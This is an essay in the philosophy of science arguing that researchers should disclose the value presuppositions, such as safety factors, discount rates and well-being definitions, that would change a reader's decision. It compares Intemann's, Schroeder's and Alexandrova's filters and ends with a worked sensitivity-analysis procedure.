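# Decision-relevance as a test of which value presuppositions a research finding must disclose

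## Value presuppositions and why no finding can list them all

A value presupposition is a commitment about what matters, or how much it matters, that a research finding depends on and the evidence does not settle. Value transparency means telling the people who use a finding which value presuppositions went into it. Many philosophers of science now think researchers owe their readers this transparency, but a single study can rest on dozens of value presuppositions, and nobody could list them all or read the full list. Under one proposed test, decision-relevance, researchers must disclose a value presupposition if replacing it with a reasonable alternative would change what a reader should do, and may leave out the others.

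### A safe dose

Whether the statement "this chemical is safe at this dose" holds can depend on the safety factor assessors choose. Suppose toxicologists fed the chemical to rats for two years, looked for liver damage, and found none at or below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. People may respond differently from rats, and some people are more sensitive than others, so the assessors divide the 50 by a safety factor. A factor of 100 gives an acceptable human dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, and a factor of 1,000 gives 0.05. Someone who takes in 0.2 is within the limit with the first factor but at four times the limit with the second.

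These doses are invented, but risk assessors do have to make this choice. Elliott (2019), in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, mentions factors of 10, 100 and 1,000, and points out that the choice among them tilts an assessment towards public health or towards economic development. The rat data cannot determine which factor to use. Experience with other chemicals helps up to a point, but beyond that the choice depends on how much protection is worth how much cost, and anyone who picks 100 has presupposed an answer to that question.

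The philosopher Rune Nyrup (2022) calls a research choice contingent if someone with the same evidence, background knowledge, methods and equipment could reasonably have chosen otherwise. A contingent choice is value-laden if the reasonable alternatives differ in their potential effects on things people care about. The choice between two equally accurate scales for weighing the rats' feed is contingent but not value-laden. The choice of safety factor is both, and its value presupposition is whatever weighting of illness against the cost of regulation would make 100 the right number.

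A value presupposition, as defined above, need not be something anyone had in mind. Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, report a distinction by the philosopher Zina Ward between values that motivate a choice, values that justify it, values that cause it, and values that the choice affects. Nyrup's definition uses only the last. A toxicologist who took 100 because the textbook did, without a thought for anyone's health or profits, has still made a value-laden choice. This needs stating because the word "values" is ambiguous. Elliott and Korf, in *Values in Science*, count four meanings that philosophers of science give it, from criteria for choosing a theory to any influence at all on a scientist's decisions, and they think much of the literature has confused them.

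### Where the choices come in

The safety factor comes near the end of the work. Long before that, someone chose to study this chemical, to examine livers rather than fertility, to stop after two years, and to use a particular strain of rat. Elliott notes that a sensitive strain will tend to overstate the risk to people and an insensitive one to understate it. Such early choices can limit what anyone can learn later. Nyrup's example is the randomised controlled trial, which is good at showing whether a treatment works on average but poor at showing who gains and who loses. If a field runs mostly trials, policy makers who care about equality will find little evidence they can use.

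Concepts can also carry value presuppositions. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency defined an endocrine disruptor as an outside agent that interferes with the body's natural hormones. The European Union and the World Health Organization also required the substance to cause adverse health effects through the hormonal system. Elliott compares the two definitions and observes that a study can show interference without showing harm. The same laboratory result can therefore qualify a substance as an endocrine disruptor under the first definition but not the second.

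Researchers also make choices about data and models. The philosopher Heather Douglas's best-known case is the research on whether dioxins, a family of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) recounts that the scientists had to agree on one reading of ambiguous data and then choose between two models. In a threshold model, the substance does no harm below a certain dose. In a linear model, the risk shrinks with the dose but never quite reaches zero. A claim of the form "safe at this dose" depends almost entirely on which model they choose.

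Economic models carry value presuppositions too, often in their units. Hofmann, Cleemput and colleagues (2014), in *Revealing and Acknowledging Value Judgments in Health Technology Assessment*, examined the procedure public bodies use to decide whether a drug or device is worth paying for. A common unit in these assessments is the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies extra years of life by a score for how good those years are. Two extra years at a score of 0.5 make one unit, and so do ten extra years at 0.1, so an analyst who uses the unit accepts that these gains are equally valuable. An analyst who prices a day of sick leave at the patient's own wage treats a well-paid person's absence as a bigger loss than a badly paid person's.

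The last choices concern presentation. Elliott and Richards imagine experts who disagree about the chance of an accident at a nuclear power plant. Whoever reports the estimates must decide whether to print all of them with their assumptions or a summary that people will understand, and that choice depends on whether they value completeness or ease of use more.

### How sure is sure enough

The value-laden choice that has had the most attention is how strong the evidence must be before a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid this choice, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is central to their job and no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a toxic ingredient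 in a lethal quantity, but we can accept with much less certainty that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects.

Philosophers now call this inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis when the two errors harm different things. Rudner did not write out the arithmetic, but it follows from decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *A* the harm of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the harm of rejecting it if it is true. The expected harm of accepting is (1 − *p*) × *A*, and the expected harm of rejecting is *p* × *R*. Accepting therefore has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *R*). If wrongly passing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, *p* must exceed 99.9 per cent. If wrongly passing the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly scrapping them, *p* must exceed 80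 per cent. The evidence bears on *p* but not on how *A* compares with *R*.

The usual statistical conventions do not avoid this. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a false alarm about one time in twenty when there is no real effect. Testing at 1 per cent reduces false alarms but, with the same amount of data, misses more real effects. When the question is whether a chemical is toxic, the stricter level means fewer needless bans but leaves more poisons undetected.

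The climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to the US Congress in June 1988 is a clear example of the disagreement. Hansen declared with high confidence that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet. Other climate researchers were reluctant to say so, and one of them, Danny Harvey, worried that policy could go badly wrong if the next ten years brought no further warming. Elliott, who retells the episode, reads it as a dispute about how much evidence was enough. Hansen feared the consequences of waiting, while his critics feared those of a false alarm.

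Scientists could try to avoid this problem by reporting the probability of a hypothesis and letting somebody else decide whether to accept it, which is roughly what the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956. Rudner had already objected that reporting the probability as *p* means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, and the evidence for that hypothesis is also incomplete. His objection proves less than it seems to, since an error in the second decimal of a probability will often harm nobody. Rudner recommended that scientists become precise about "what value judgments are being and might have been made" in an inquiry. This is already close to value transparency, and the words "might have been" matter because they direct attention to the alternatives.

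### From value-free science to value transparency

Rudner argued against the value-free ideal. Its defenders let moral and political values guide the choice of topic and the use of results, but not scientists' judgment of what the evidence supports. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, connects this division with the 1930s and 1940s, when philosophers wanted to keep science above the brutal cultural conflicts of the time.

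Douglas did the most to discredit the value-free ideal, by extending Rudner's argument in two ways. First, scientists can make errors whenever they choose a method, describe data or interpret results, as well as when they reach a final verdict. Second, scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to harm others through recklessness or negligence. In Elliott and Richards's version, wrongly calling a chemical deadly leads to expensive and pointless regulation, and wrongly calling it harmless lets people die. A scientist who refuses to weigh those outcomes is negligent. Elliott and Richards say the ideal is widely rejected, though it still has defenders and several philosophers have recently tried to revive some form of it.

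If values can't be kept out of research, disclosing them may be the next best thing. Elliott and Resnik (2014) argued for this in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, using a dispute over European policy on endocrine disruptors. Eighteen journal editors had accused the European Commission of ignoring basic toxicology. They believed it planned to treat harm in animals as relevant to humans unless shown otherwise, and to assume that no dose was free of risk. Forty-one scientists replied that the editors were mixing science with politics. Elliott and Resnik thought both sides were relying on unstated standards of evidence. Requiring human studies guards against false alarms, but it also prevents society from acting until people are measurably ill. Neither side's standard followed from the data, and the dispute would have been clearer if each side had explained its assumptions.

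Elliott's later paper states the aim more exactly: ideally, readers should be able to see how the results would have differed if the researchers had made important judgments differently. Nobody can meet this aim for a whole study.

### Why a complete list fails

The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* introduces a catalogue by the risk analyst Adam Finkel of 65 value-laden decisions in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses in money. Finkel describes how analysts usually make each decision and offers at least one alternative. Some of the 65 are easy to miss. *Disinfecting Cost-Benefit Analysis of Hidden Value-Laden Constraints* (Finkel 2016) describes analysts who say they do not treat people differently according to income, yet count a cost the same whether it takes a millionth of one person's wealth or half of another's. The total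 of 65 is somewhat arbitrary, because most choices divide into smaller ones. For example, "feed the rats for two years" includes choices about the number of dose levels, the spacing between them, the age of the rats and the rule for handling animals that die early.

A bare list of 65 items, though short enough to fit on a few pages, does not deliver what Elliott asks for. It warns readers that the result might have been different without telling them whether it would have been, or in which direction. To find that out, someone has to work through the alternatives. Twenty choices with two options each give 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, different analyses, which would take a computer twelve days at one analysis a second. At the same rate, Finkel's 65 decisions, with two options each, would take more than a trillion years. Changing one choice at a time takes far less computing, with only twenty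 reruns for twenty choices, but it misses cases where two changes matter only together. Some alternatives can't be computed at all, because the study never collected the data. If the toxicologists looked only at livers, no reanalysis can show effects on fertility, and a critic who cares about fertility needs a new experiment.

Researchers also make some choices without knowing it. Elliott and Resnik cite psychological studies in which financial interests swayed people's judgment even when they had been warned and sincerely tried to be objective, and note that people tend to underestimate such influences. They also cite surveys of professional toxicologists in which men rated chemical risks lower than women did, and industry employees rated them lower than academics did. A disclosure form is unlikely to capture these influences, because a toxicologist who judges a risk to be small as a result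 of years in a company laboratory may not know that the experience affected the judgment.

Know-how raises a similar problem, because people can rarely put it fully into words. Majszak argues in *Beyond values* that climate scientists handle some kinds of uncertainty with tacit knowledge and intuition, which are as personal as values and which critics can easily mistake for values. Other choices were made years earlier by other people. Much regulatory testing follows standard guidelines from bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and a laboratory that follows one may never notice the choices built into it.

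Even if researchers could list every presupposition, readers would still have to make sense of the list. Metzen, in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, separates disclosing information from communicating it, which requires that a particular audience can follow the information and judge its standing. Disclosure without explanation may make honest experts look compromised, and advisers who have declared an interest may feel freer to give slanted advice. In a safety opinion with 65 declared presuppositions, the choice between a safety factor of 100 and one of 1,000 might be number 41, between the strain of rat and the rounding rule. A reader with ten minutes would be worse informed by that list than by a single sentence about the safety factor.

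Schwenkenbecher, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Cannot Separate Evidence From Values in Public Policy*, find that the value commitments that determine what evidence policy makers use rarely come into the open. Researchers could therefore disclose much more than they do now before disclosing too much. But advice to disclose more doesn't tell a researcher with one page to spare which presuppositions to include.

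### Betz's way of telling everything

Betz, who defends the value-free ideal, makes the most serious attempt at completeness. He grants that Rudner and Douglas would be right if scientists had to give policy makers plain statements, such as "dioxins cause cancer" or "dioxins do not". Under uncertainty, either statement could be wrong, and the evidence does not determine which risk to take. But scientists can instead give a range where the data are ambiguous, run every plausible model, try several levels of statistical significance, and report all the results. They can also put an assumption in an "if" clause. The toxicologists would then say that an intake of 0.2 milligrams is within the limit if one uses a safety factor of 100 and above it if one uses 1,000. They would not have chosen a factor, so the value judgment would pass to whoever sets the limit.

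Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells a government which consequences of one policy are possible and which consequences of another can be ruled out, and leaves elected politicians to decide how much risk to run. Betz's real example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, from processes that scientists barely understand to quantities with a full probability distribution, and prescribes a suitable kind of statement for each. Betz answers Rudner's point that a report of uncertainty is itself uncertain by proposing that scientists keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as "coal burns". Betz thinks a claim that secure leaves no practical risk of error for a value judgment to manage.

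Nyrup raises three difficulties. Scientists make too many contingent choices to analyse and report more than a small fraction of them. Many decision-makers cannot follow the language needed to state the uncertainties exactly, such as imprecise probabilities or fuzzy logic. And scientists cannot fully spell out their tacit knowledge. These difficulties prevent any list from being complete, and moving assumptions into the "if" clause does not remove them, since somebody has to notice an assumption before moving it.

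Other critics object that making a claim certain can make it too vague to use. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* gives the example of a forecast that the average surface temperature will change by somewhere between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. That forecast is about as safe as "coal burns", but no one could use it to plan a sea wall. Elliott and Richards add that scientists who describe a range still have to decide which possibilities belong in it. Even the IPCC example is disputed. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, contends that the panel still has to "translate" claims and that the argument from inductive risk applies to its work.

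Betz responds to the complaint about feasibility that scientists may well lack the time, money or brainpower to find and test every uncertainty, but that this is a practical shortfall, and an ideal can be worth approaching even if nobody reaches it. This is a reasonable defence of the ideal, since scientists still aim for accuracy even though their instruments have limits. It is less help to the person writing the report, because someone who can test and explain only five of 65 choices comes equally close to completeness with any five, and some sets of five would be useless to the reader.

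Scientists could be wrong even that coal burns, but Betz says they need not report doubts of that sort because they are "simply not decision-relevant". So the most thorough programme of disclosure on offer already filters uncertainties by their relevance to a decision. Douglas had already objected, in a passage Betz quotes, that calling an uncertainty unimportant is always a moral judgment. If that is right, anyone who shortens the list by asking what matters to a decision adds a further value presupposition about whose decision counts and what would be at stake in getting it wrong.

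## The proposal to disclose only what would make a difference

The philosophers Kristen Intemann and Andrew Schroeder have each proposed a way to decide which value presuppositions to disclose. Both start from the decision a finding's user has to make, and both borrow from medicine, where doctors must also choose what to tell each patient.

### Intemann's argument from trust

Intemann (2024) asks what would give non-experts good reason to trust experts. Non-experts have to trust someone, because they must choose treatments and support or oppose policies, and they can't check most of the science themselves. For Intemann, their trust is well placed if they have good reason to believe that the scientists are in a position to know, follow reliable standards, are honest, and care about the people their work affects.

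Openness about values can supply evidence for all four. Suppose a toxicologist admits that a safety limit partly reflects a judgment about how to weigh illness against cost. The admission shows readers where the toxicologist's expertise ends. It also invites criticism of the judgment, as reliable inquiry should, and it is honest. Readers who weigh illness and cost differently can then make up their own minds, and enabling them to do so is one way of showing concern for them.

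Intemann answers the objection that a complete account is impractical by arguing that a duty to be open need not be a duty to say everything. Doctors must tell patients the truth, but nobody thinks they must describe every fact about the disease and every way of treating it. A patient who heard all of that would be overwhelmed, confused and less able to decide for themselves. The duty exists to support the patient's decision, so it does not cover information that would hinder it.

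Intemann concludes that science communicators should disclose at least the assumptions that "might reasonably make a foreseeable difference" to laypeople's assessments of the science or to their decisions about what to do or support. When communicators report on a toxic substance, they should explain that the finding could be wrong and whether the assessors worried more about harm to health or about needless regulation. They need not describe every step at which that worry influenced the work.

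The word "might" in the rule means that a communicator who suspects that an assumption matters should mention it without waiting for proof. "Reasonably" excludes readers who would change their minds for no good reason, and "foreseeable" excludes effects the communicator could not have anticipated. Intemann adds that scientists can disclose only the values they are aware of. These qualifications make the rule workable, but two honest toxicologists who anticipate different effects could follow it and disclose different things.

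The comparison with doctors supports this rule better than the four conditions of trust do. If honesty requires scientists to disclose the values in their work, it seems to require this even when those values make no difference to anyone. A toxicologist's judgment can also fall outside toxicology whether or not a decision depends on it. Intemann could answer that honesty forbids misleading people, and that leaving out something irrelevant misleads nobody. That seems right, but it judges honesty by what matters to the reader's decision. Someone who thinks scientists owe the public a full account of themselves, useful or not, has no reason to accept that standard.

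### Schroeder's argument from informed decisions

*An Ethical Framework for Presenting Scientific Results to Policy-Makers* (Schroeder 2022) begins with a ranking from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury, in a unit that combines early death with illness. Heart disease caused by blocked arteries came first in 2016, with 174.6 million units. All cancers together accounted for 213.2 million, but cancer did not appear in the top fifteen because the researchers had ranked cancers by site, so lung cancer came 19th and liver cancer 32nd. By contrast, they had counted all road injuries as one item.

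A ranking with cancer at the top would have been just as true and clear. Schroeder reviews the usual codes of scientific ethics, which require honesty, clarity, openness, objectivity and respect for the field's conventions, and finds that they allow researchers to publish either version. Researchers could therefore pick the one that favours their own causes, and policy-makers would have trouble noticing.

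Schroeder argues by analogy with medicine. A patient has the right to decide on a treatment but lacks the doctor's knowledge, and the doctor cannot pass all of it on, so the patient is vulnerable and has little choice but to trust the doctor. Medical ethics therefore requires doctors to present information in a way that helps patients decide by their own values. A doctor should tell a patient in a "meat is murder" T-shirt that a pill contains gelatin, but can probably leave this out for a patient who is eating a ham sandwich. Policy-makers likewise have the authority to decide, and scientists have knowledge that they cannot fully convey. Scientists should therefore have a similar duty, unless some other difference between the cases matters. Schroeder calls this the informed decision-making framework.

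The proposal gives a definite meaning to the vague demand that scientists report their results completely. A presentation is complete enough if it includes the information in every form likely to be "materially relevant" to the policy-maker's decision, a phrase close to the legal standard of materiality. Other considerations can outweigh the duty to report this completely.

By this standard an extra figure can make a report worse. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.38 metres by 2099 in one scenario. It disclosed that the range left out ice sheets sliding into the sea, which nobody could yet model and which might add anything from nothing to several metres. But whoever builds a sea wall needs to know the total rise, and for that purpose the upper figure of 0.38 was close to useless. Schroeder agrees with Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer, who had analysed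 the case earlier, that the scientists should have offered a rough guess about the ice and marked it as highly uncertain. Failing that, "at least 0.18 metres" would have been better than the range.

Schroeder sides with the published ranking in listing cancers separately. Screening and treatment programmes mostly target particular cancers, so a health ministry choosing among them needs a figure for each cancer. A transport ministry can use the combined figure for road injuries, because speed limits and road repairs prevent many kinds of road injury.

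Schroeder offers two further considerations in favour of the framework. Many scientists already say that their role is to inform decisions, and the framework explains why existing codes require honesty and clarity, since both help people to decide well. A rival framework could probably make similar claims, so the case for this one depends mostly on the analogy. The analogy holds well for vulnerability but less well for acquaintance, because a doctor can ask the patient what matters, while a report's author may never meet its readers. Schroeder works on the question of whose values should count but does not claim to have settled it.

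Schroeder accepts that the framework also has a drawback. Some conservation biologists see changing how society values nature as part of their job. When they address a government that cares more about economic growth, they would have to present their results in light of that government's values, provided those are politically legitimate. They could still campaign as citizens. Schroeder points out that judges and military officers also face restrictions on political advocacy, and argues that democratic self-government justifies this restriction on scientists.

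Schroeder's proposal is about the presentation of results in general, and Schroeder doubts that transparency can resolve every worry about values in science. Sometimes the framework requires more than disclosure, because a reader who knows about a value presupposition may still be unable to work out what follows from the alternative. Most people who think about health policy agree that it matters how health is distributed, yet cost-effectiveness studies usually add up quality-adjusted life years without regard to who gets them. A minister who learns this usually cannot correct for it, because that takes detailed data the minister does not have. It would help if the researchers also reported results that give weight to equality.

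### Three tests that come apart

Schroeder's standard is a test of decision-relevance. Intemann's rule covers decision-relevant presuppositions and also those that would change how far a reader trusts the finding or the people behind it. A test of conclusion-relevance depends only on whether the stated finding would change, so researchers can apply it without knowing anything about their readers.

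These tests can give different results for the same report. The toxicologists' limit, for example, was 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day with a safety factor of 100 and 0.05 with a factor of 1,000. Suppose a town council will filter its water only if the heaviest drinkers get more than the official limit from it, and they get 0.02. The choice of safety factor changes the limit tenfold, but the council can leave the water unfiltered either way, so the choice is conclusion-relevant but not decision-relevant. If the heaviest drinkers got 0.2, the choice would be both, because they would be over the limit only with the factor of 1,000.

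The report also covers the workers who make the chemical. The researchers chose to write that exposure doubles the risk of a rare liver disease because people remember risks stated that way. They could have written that the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, which would be the same finding, since both statements rest on the same counts. But a worker who reads only that the risk doubles could reasonably think of quitting, while one who sees the actual rates has little reason to. Schroeder cites a proof by Jan Sprenger and Jacob Stegenga that, under standard assumptions in decision theory, absolute differences in risk are relevant to rational choices about treatments and policies, while relative risks typically are not. The preference for a memorable figure over a useful one is therefore decision-relevant but not conclusion-relevant.

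Finally, the toxicologists had to decide how strong signs of damage had to be to count. They set a high bar because they thought a needless ban would be worse than a missed poison. When a colleague repeats the analysis with a lower bar, the rats still show no damage at 50 milligrams, so the limit stays the same and neither the council nor the workers have reason to act differently. A resident who hears about the high bar may still change their assessment of the toxicologists, concluding that they put the manufacturer first and perhaps reading their next report with more suspicion.

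This last kind of case is a difficulty for Intemann's version. As Intemann acknowledges, many people believe that good science contains no values, and for them almost any disclosed value would count against a study. If their reactions counted, the list of values to disclose would return to its full length. Intemann regards a loss of trust based on this mistake as unjustified, so the word "reasonably" presumably excludes it. But then communicators must judge which suspicions are reasonable, and the suspicious resident's seems to be. One could read "assessments of the science" more narrowly, as judgments of how well the evidence supports the finding. That shortens the list but leaves out the high bar, which bears on whether the toxicologists care about the town. Intemann's argument from trust supports the broad reading, though the comparison with doctors supports the narrow one.

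### Rules that analysts already follow

US intelligence analysts have had to solve a similar problem for assumptions of every kind. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, they must state an assumption when it is the "linchpin of an argument" or when it bridges a key gap in the information. They must also explain what would follow for their judgments if the assumption were wrong. The US Intelligence Community dates the directive's latest approval to June 2023. The word "linchpin" comes from a CIA manager named MacEachin, who, according to a *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, urged analysts to spell out the assumptions behind their arguments.

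This is mainly a test of conclusion-relevance, because a linchpin is an assumption the argument depends on, whatever the president or a general then does with the argument. The directive covers the reader's needs in a separate standard, relevance to the customer. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece on reforming intelligence analysis, criticizes the placement of this standard only fifth in a list of nine, although Sherman Kent, one of the field's founders, treated usefulness to the decision-maker as a key measure of quality.

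The rule about gaps in the information is broader and suits value presuppositions well, since they too come in where the evidence runs out. The directive's requirement that analysts name indicators where appropriate does not carry over. Indicators are events that would change the analysts' judgment if someone detected them. An analyst who assumes that a government will not mobilise its reserves can name troop trains as an indicator, but no observation of that kind could show that a safety factor of 100 gave too little weight to illness. For a value presupposition, the analyst has to replace "if this is wrong" with "if you weigh these things differently", and then work out the consequences in the same way.

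Muehlhauser (2017) gives similar advice under the name "reasoning transparency", in a guide for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The guide starts from a reader's question, "How should I update my view in response to this?" Its main recommendations are to open with a summary, to mark which considerations matter most to the main conclusions, and to indicate how confident the writer is in each major claim and why. As an extreme case, Muehlhauser describes the charity evaluator GiveWell's review of a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The review has 125 endnotes and gives a source or a reason for nearly every substantive claim. Muehlhauser thinks this much documentation is not worth the effort for most analysts.

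How much explanation is worthwhile depends on what the document is for. Coefficient Giving considers near-complete explanation appropriate for GiveWell, which exists mainly to make recommendations to the public, but not for itself. Muehlhauser's alternative, which takes less work, is to say plainly what most supports a conclusion. Muehlhauser's report on insomnia makes clear that its conclusions rest almost entirely on randomised trials. Muehlhauser admits that an earlier report, on carbohydrates and obesity, left readers to guess that trials had played the largest part.

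The guide also shows how to declare an assumption without defending it. In a report on which animals are conscious, Muehlhauser listed four assumptions about the nature of consciousness, linked to the debates about them, and explained that arguing for them was beyond the report's scope. Readers also learn that Muehlhauser found all four persuasive before starting the investigation, so they should not mistake these assumptions for results. A toxicologist could do the same for a safety factor in two sentences. That would take much less work than what Directive 203 requires, but the town at 0.2 milligrams would not learn from it that a different factor would put it over the limit.

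### Disclosing what people disagree about

Another filter for value presuppositions could be whether people reasonably disagree about them. The case for this filter is clearest in research whose subject itself involves a value. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), Alexandrova calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing, which includes elements such as competence and a sense of meaning. Choosing one of these measures means taking a position on what it is for a life to go well.

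Alexandrova sees two dangers in such claims. Researchers may impose a view of well-being on people who have good reason to reject it, or they may fail to notice that they hold one. Alexandrova illustrates the second danger by quoting a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

Alexandrova is not satisfied with putting the definition into an "if" clause, much as Betz recommends for other assumptions. Researchers could write "if well-being is life satisfaction, then...", but they would still have to choose which definitions to try, and some traditions understand well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. Value judgments also recur throughout the work, for instance when researchers studying children have to distinguish healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. Alexandrova thinks scientists often make these judgments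 well because of what they know. Psychologists who have seen what orphanages do to children have reason to count attachment as part of a child's well-being.

Alexandrova keeps mixed claims in science and proposes three rules for them. Researchers should state their value presuppositions and acknowledge alternatives. They should check whether the finding still holds when one contested view is replaced by another. If it does not, they should put the choice between views to a deliberation among scholars of well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use the results and the people whom the results will affect. Alexandrova's closest real example of such a deliberation is a consultation by the UK's Office for National Statistics between 2010 and 2012, which invited the public to comment on proposed measures of national well-being. The office settled on a broad mix that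 included happiness, life satisfaction, life expectancy and education.

These rules imply a different filter from Schroeder's, though Alexandrova does not present them as a way to shorten a list. If a finding holds under every disputed definition, researchers can skip the deliberation, but Alexandrova says they should still state which view of well-being each measure presupposes. A strict test of conclusion-relevance or decision-relevance would let them leave this out.

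The filters often give the same result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. People disagree about which measure to use, and the choice changes whether we conclude that economic growth makes people better off. A government that wants to promote well-being needs to know which measure a study used.

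Now suppose that long commutes lower well-being on all three of the psychologists' definitions. A transport planner should do the same thing whichever definition is right, so decision-relevance gives no reason to mention them. But the fact that the definitions are contested does give a reason, because commuters may object to having their lives scored by a standard they reject, even if another standard would have given the same result. A more practical reason is that a list of the definitions shows which ones the researchers tested. Readers who think that well-being consists in something else can then see that their view wasn't tested, which they couldn't tell from a bare assurance that the result is robust.

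A test of contestedness can also miss presuppositions, because people may not argue about one they haven't noticed. Precision is about as uncontroversial a value as science has, so this test would have missed the range of 0.18 to 0.38 metres until Keohane and colleagues objected to it. The choice to report that a risk doubles looks just as uncontroversial. A test of decision-relevance can catch both, since somebody has to ask what a coastal planner or a factory worker would do with the number. A test of contestedness would also miss the Treasury economist's definition of evaluation in an office where everyone shares it, however many policies depend on it.

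Intemann in effect combines the filters by holding that communicators should also anticipate value assumptions on which people could reasonably disagree. Without restraint, this would bring back much of the long list, because a determined critic can dispute nearly anything. But a presupposition that is contested and makes no difference to the result needs very little space. Alexandrova notes that a single sentence in the methods section will sometimes do, and a researcher who has checked the alternatives can use that sentence to name them and report that the finding holds under each. Presuppositions that would change a decision need more space, because readers have to see the result under the alternative.

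## How to test whether a presupposition changes a conclusion or a decision

Researchers have to try every reasonable alternative before they can write that a finding holds under all of them. The usual method is sensitivity analysis, rerunning an analysis with changed assumptions to see whether the result changes. Analysts mostly do this for uncertain facts, such as next year's fuel price, but the same arithmetic works for values. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, applies the method to moral uncertainty because its author could find no thorough account of how to do so.

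### The procedure

The test has five steps.

1. List the value presuppositions behind the finding.
2. For each one, write down what the study used and the range of values that a reasonable person might use instead.
3. Recompute the results with other values from those ranges.
4. Compare each new result with the original, to see whether the stated conclusion has changed and whether a user of the finding should now choose a different option.
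5. Disclose the presuppositions that change either, with the result under the alternative.

British civil servants already run a similar test. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for comparing policy options, tells them to give a central estimate of each cost and benefit, with the lowest and highest values it "might reasonably take", and to rerun the comparison with changed assumptions. Most of these assumptions are about facts, but analysts who give extra weight to gains for poorer households must also report the unweighted figures, so that ministers can see how the weights affected the results.

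Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had AI agents carry out the first four steps on published cancer studies. The agents listed up to 20 analytical choices per paper, proposed defensible alternatives and reran the analysis with each. They could record that a finding changed, needed a qualification or was stable, but also that the evidence was inconclusive, the data were missing or they had not run the comparison. A test of value presuppositions needs these last three labels too. If a study never collected the data for an alternative, researchers don't know whether the presupposition matters and should not record that it makes no difference.

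### Two health programmes

Suppose a health ministry will fund one of two programmes, which cost $5 million each. Programme A would give people 100 extra years of healthy life now, and Programme B would give them 240 in 20 years' time. The ministry's analysts discount later benefits at 3 per cent a year, so they divide B's 240 years by 1.03<sup>20</sup> and get 132.9. They recommend B because this is more than A's 100.

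The recommendation depends on at least two value presuppositions. One is the discount rate, which sets how much less a healthy year counts if it comes later, and the other is that a healthy year counts the same whoever gets it. Some readers would multiply the gains of A's beneficiaries by 1.25 because they are poorer than B's. Suppose reasonable people use discount rates of up to 4 per cent and weights of up to 1.25.

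| Change | Programme A | Programme B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 132.9 | B |
| Discount rate of 4% | 100 | 109.5 | B |
| Weight of 1.25 for A's beneficiaries | 125 | 132.9 | B |
| Both | 125 | 109.5 | A |

Either change on its own leaves B ahead, but the two together put A ahead.

### The definitions

Write v for a complete set of value presuppositions, which in the example is a discount rate and a weight. Write v₀ for the set the study used and R for the reasonable range. Let U(d, v) be how good option d is, given the study's evidence, for someone with values v. The best option under v is then

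d\*(v) = the option d for which U(d, v) is highest.

The presuppositions v₀ are decision-relevant if d\*(v) differs from d\*(v₀) for at least one v in R. In the example, v₀ is decision-relevant because d\*(v₀) is B, but d\*(v) is A when v is a rate of 4 per cent with a weight of 1.25.

The test for conclusion-relevance compares stated findings instead of best options. If c(v) is the finding that the study would state under v, then v₀ is conclusion-relevant if c(v) differs from c(v₀) for some v in R. The result depends on how the finding is worded. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, "B is worth 132.9 healthy years" is false, but "B is worth more than A" is still true. Researchers can therefore make a presupposition conclusion-irrelevant by stating their finding more vaguely. They can't make it decision-irrelevant this way, because rewording the finding doesn't change the ministry's options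 or the merits of each.

Goda and Yamada (2021), in *Probabilistic threshold analysis by pairwise stochastic approximation for decision-making under uncertainty*, define a best option in nearly the same way for decisions that depend on uncertain facts, such as the chance that a drug has side effects. They then examine how the best option changes as someone learns those facts. They allow ties to be broken arbitrarily, which is harmless here too, because a reader for whom A and B are equally good loses nothing by taking either.

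### Switching values

Analysts do not have to try every value in a range. They can work out the switching value, which is the value of an assumption at which the preferred option changes. For the discount rate r, that is where B's discounted gain equals A's:

240 / (1 + r)<sup>20</sup> = 100, which gives r ≈ 4.5 per cent.

The switching value for the weight on A's beneficiaries is 132.9 / 100, or about 1.33. Both switching values lie outside the reasonable range, so neither presupposition is decision-relevant by itself. A switching value also helps readers who disagree about the range. Someone who discounts at 5 per cent can see that A is the better choice at that rate, even if the analysts thought 5 per cent unreasonable.

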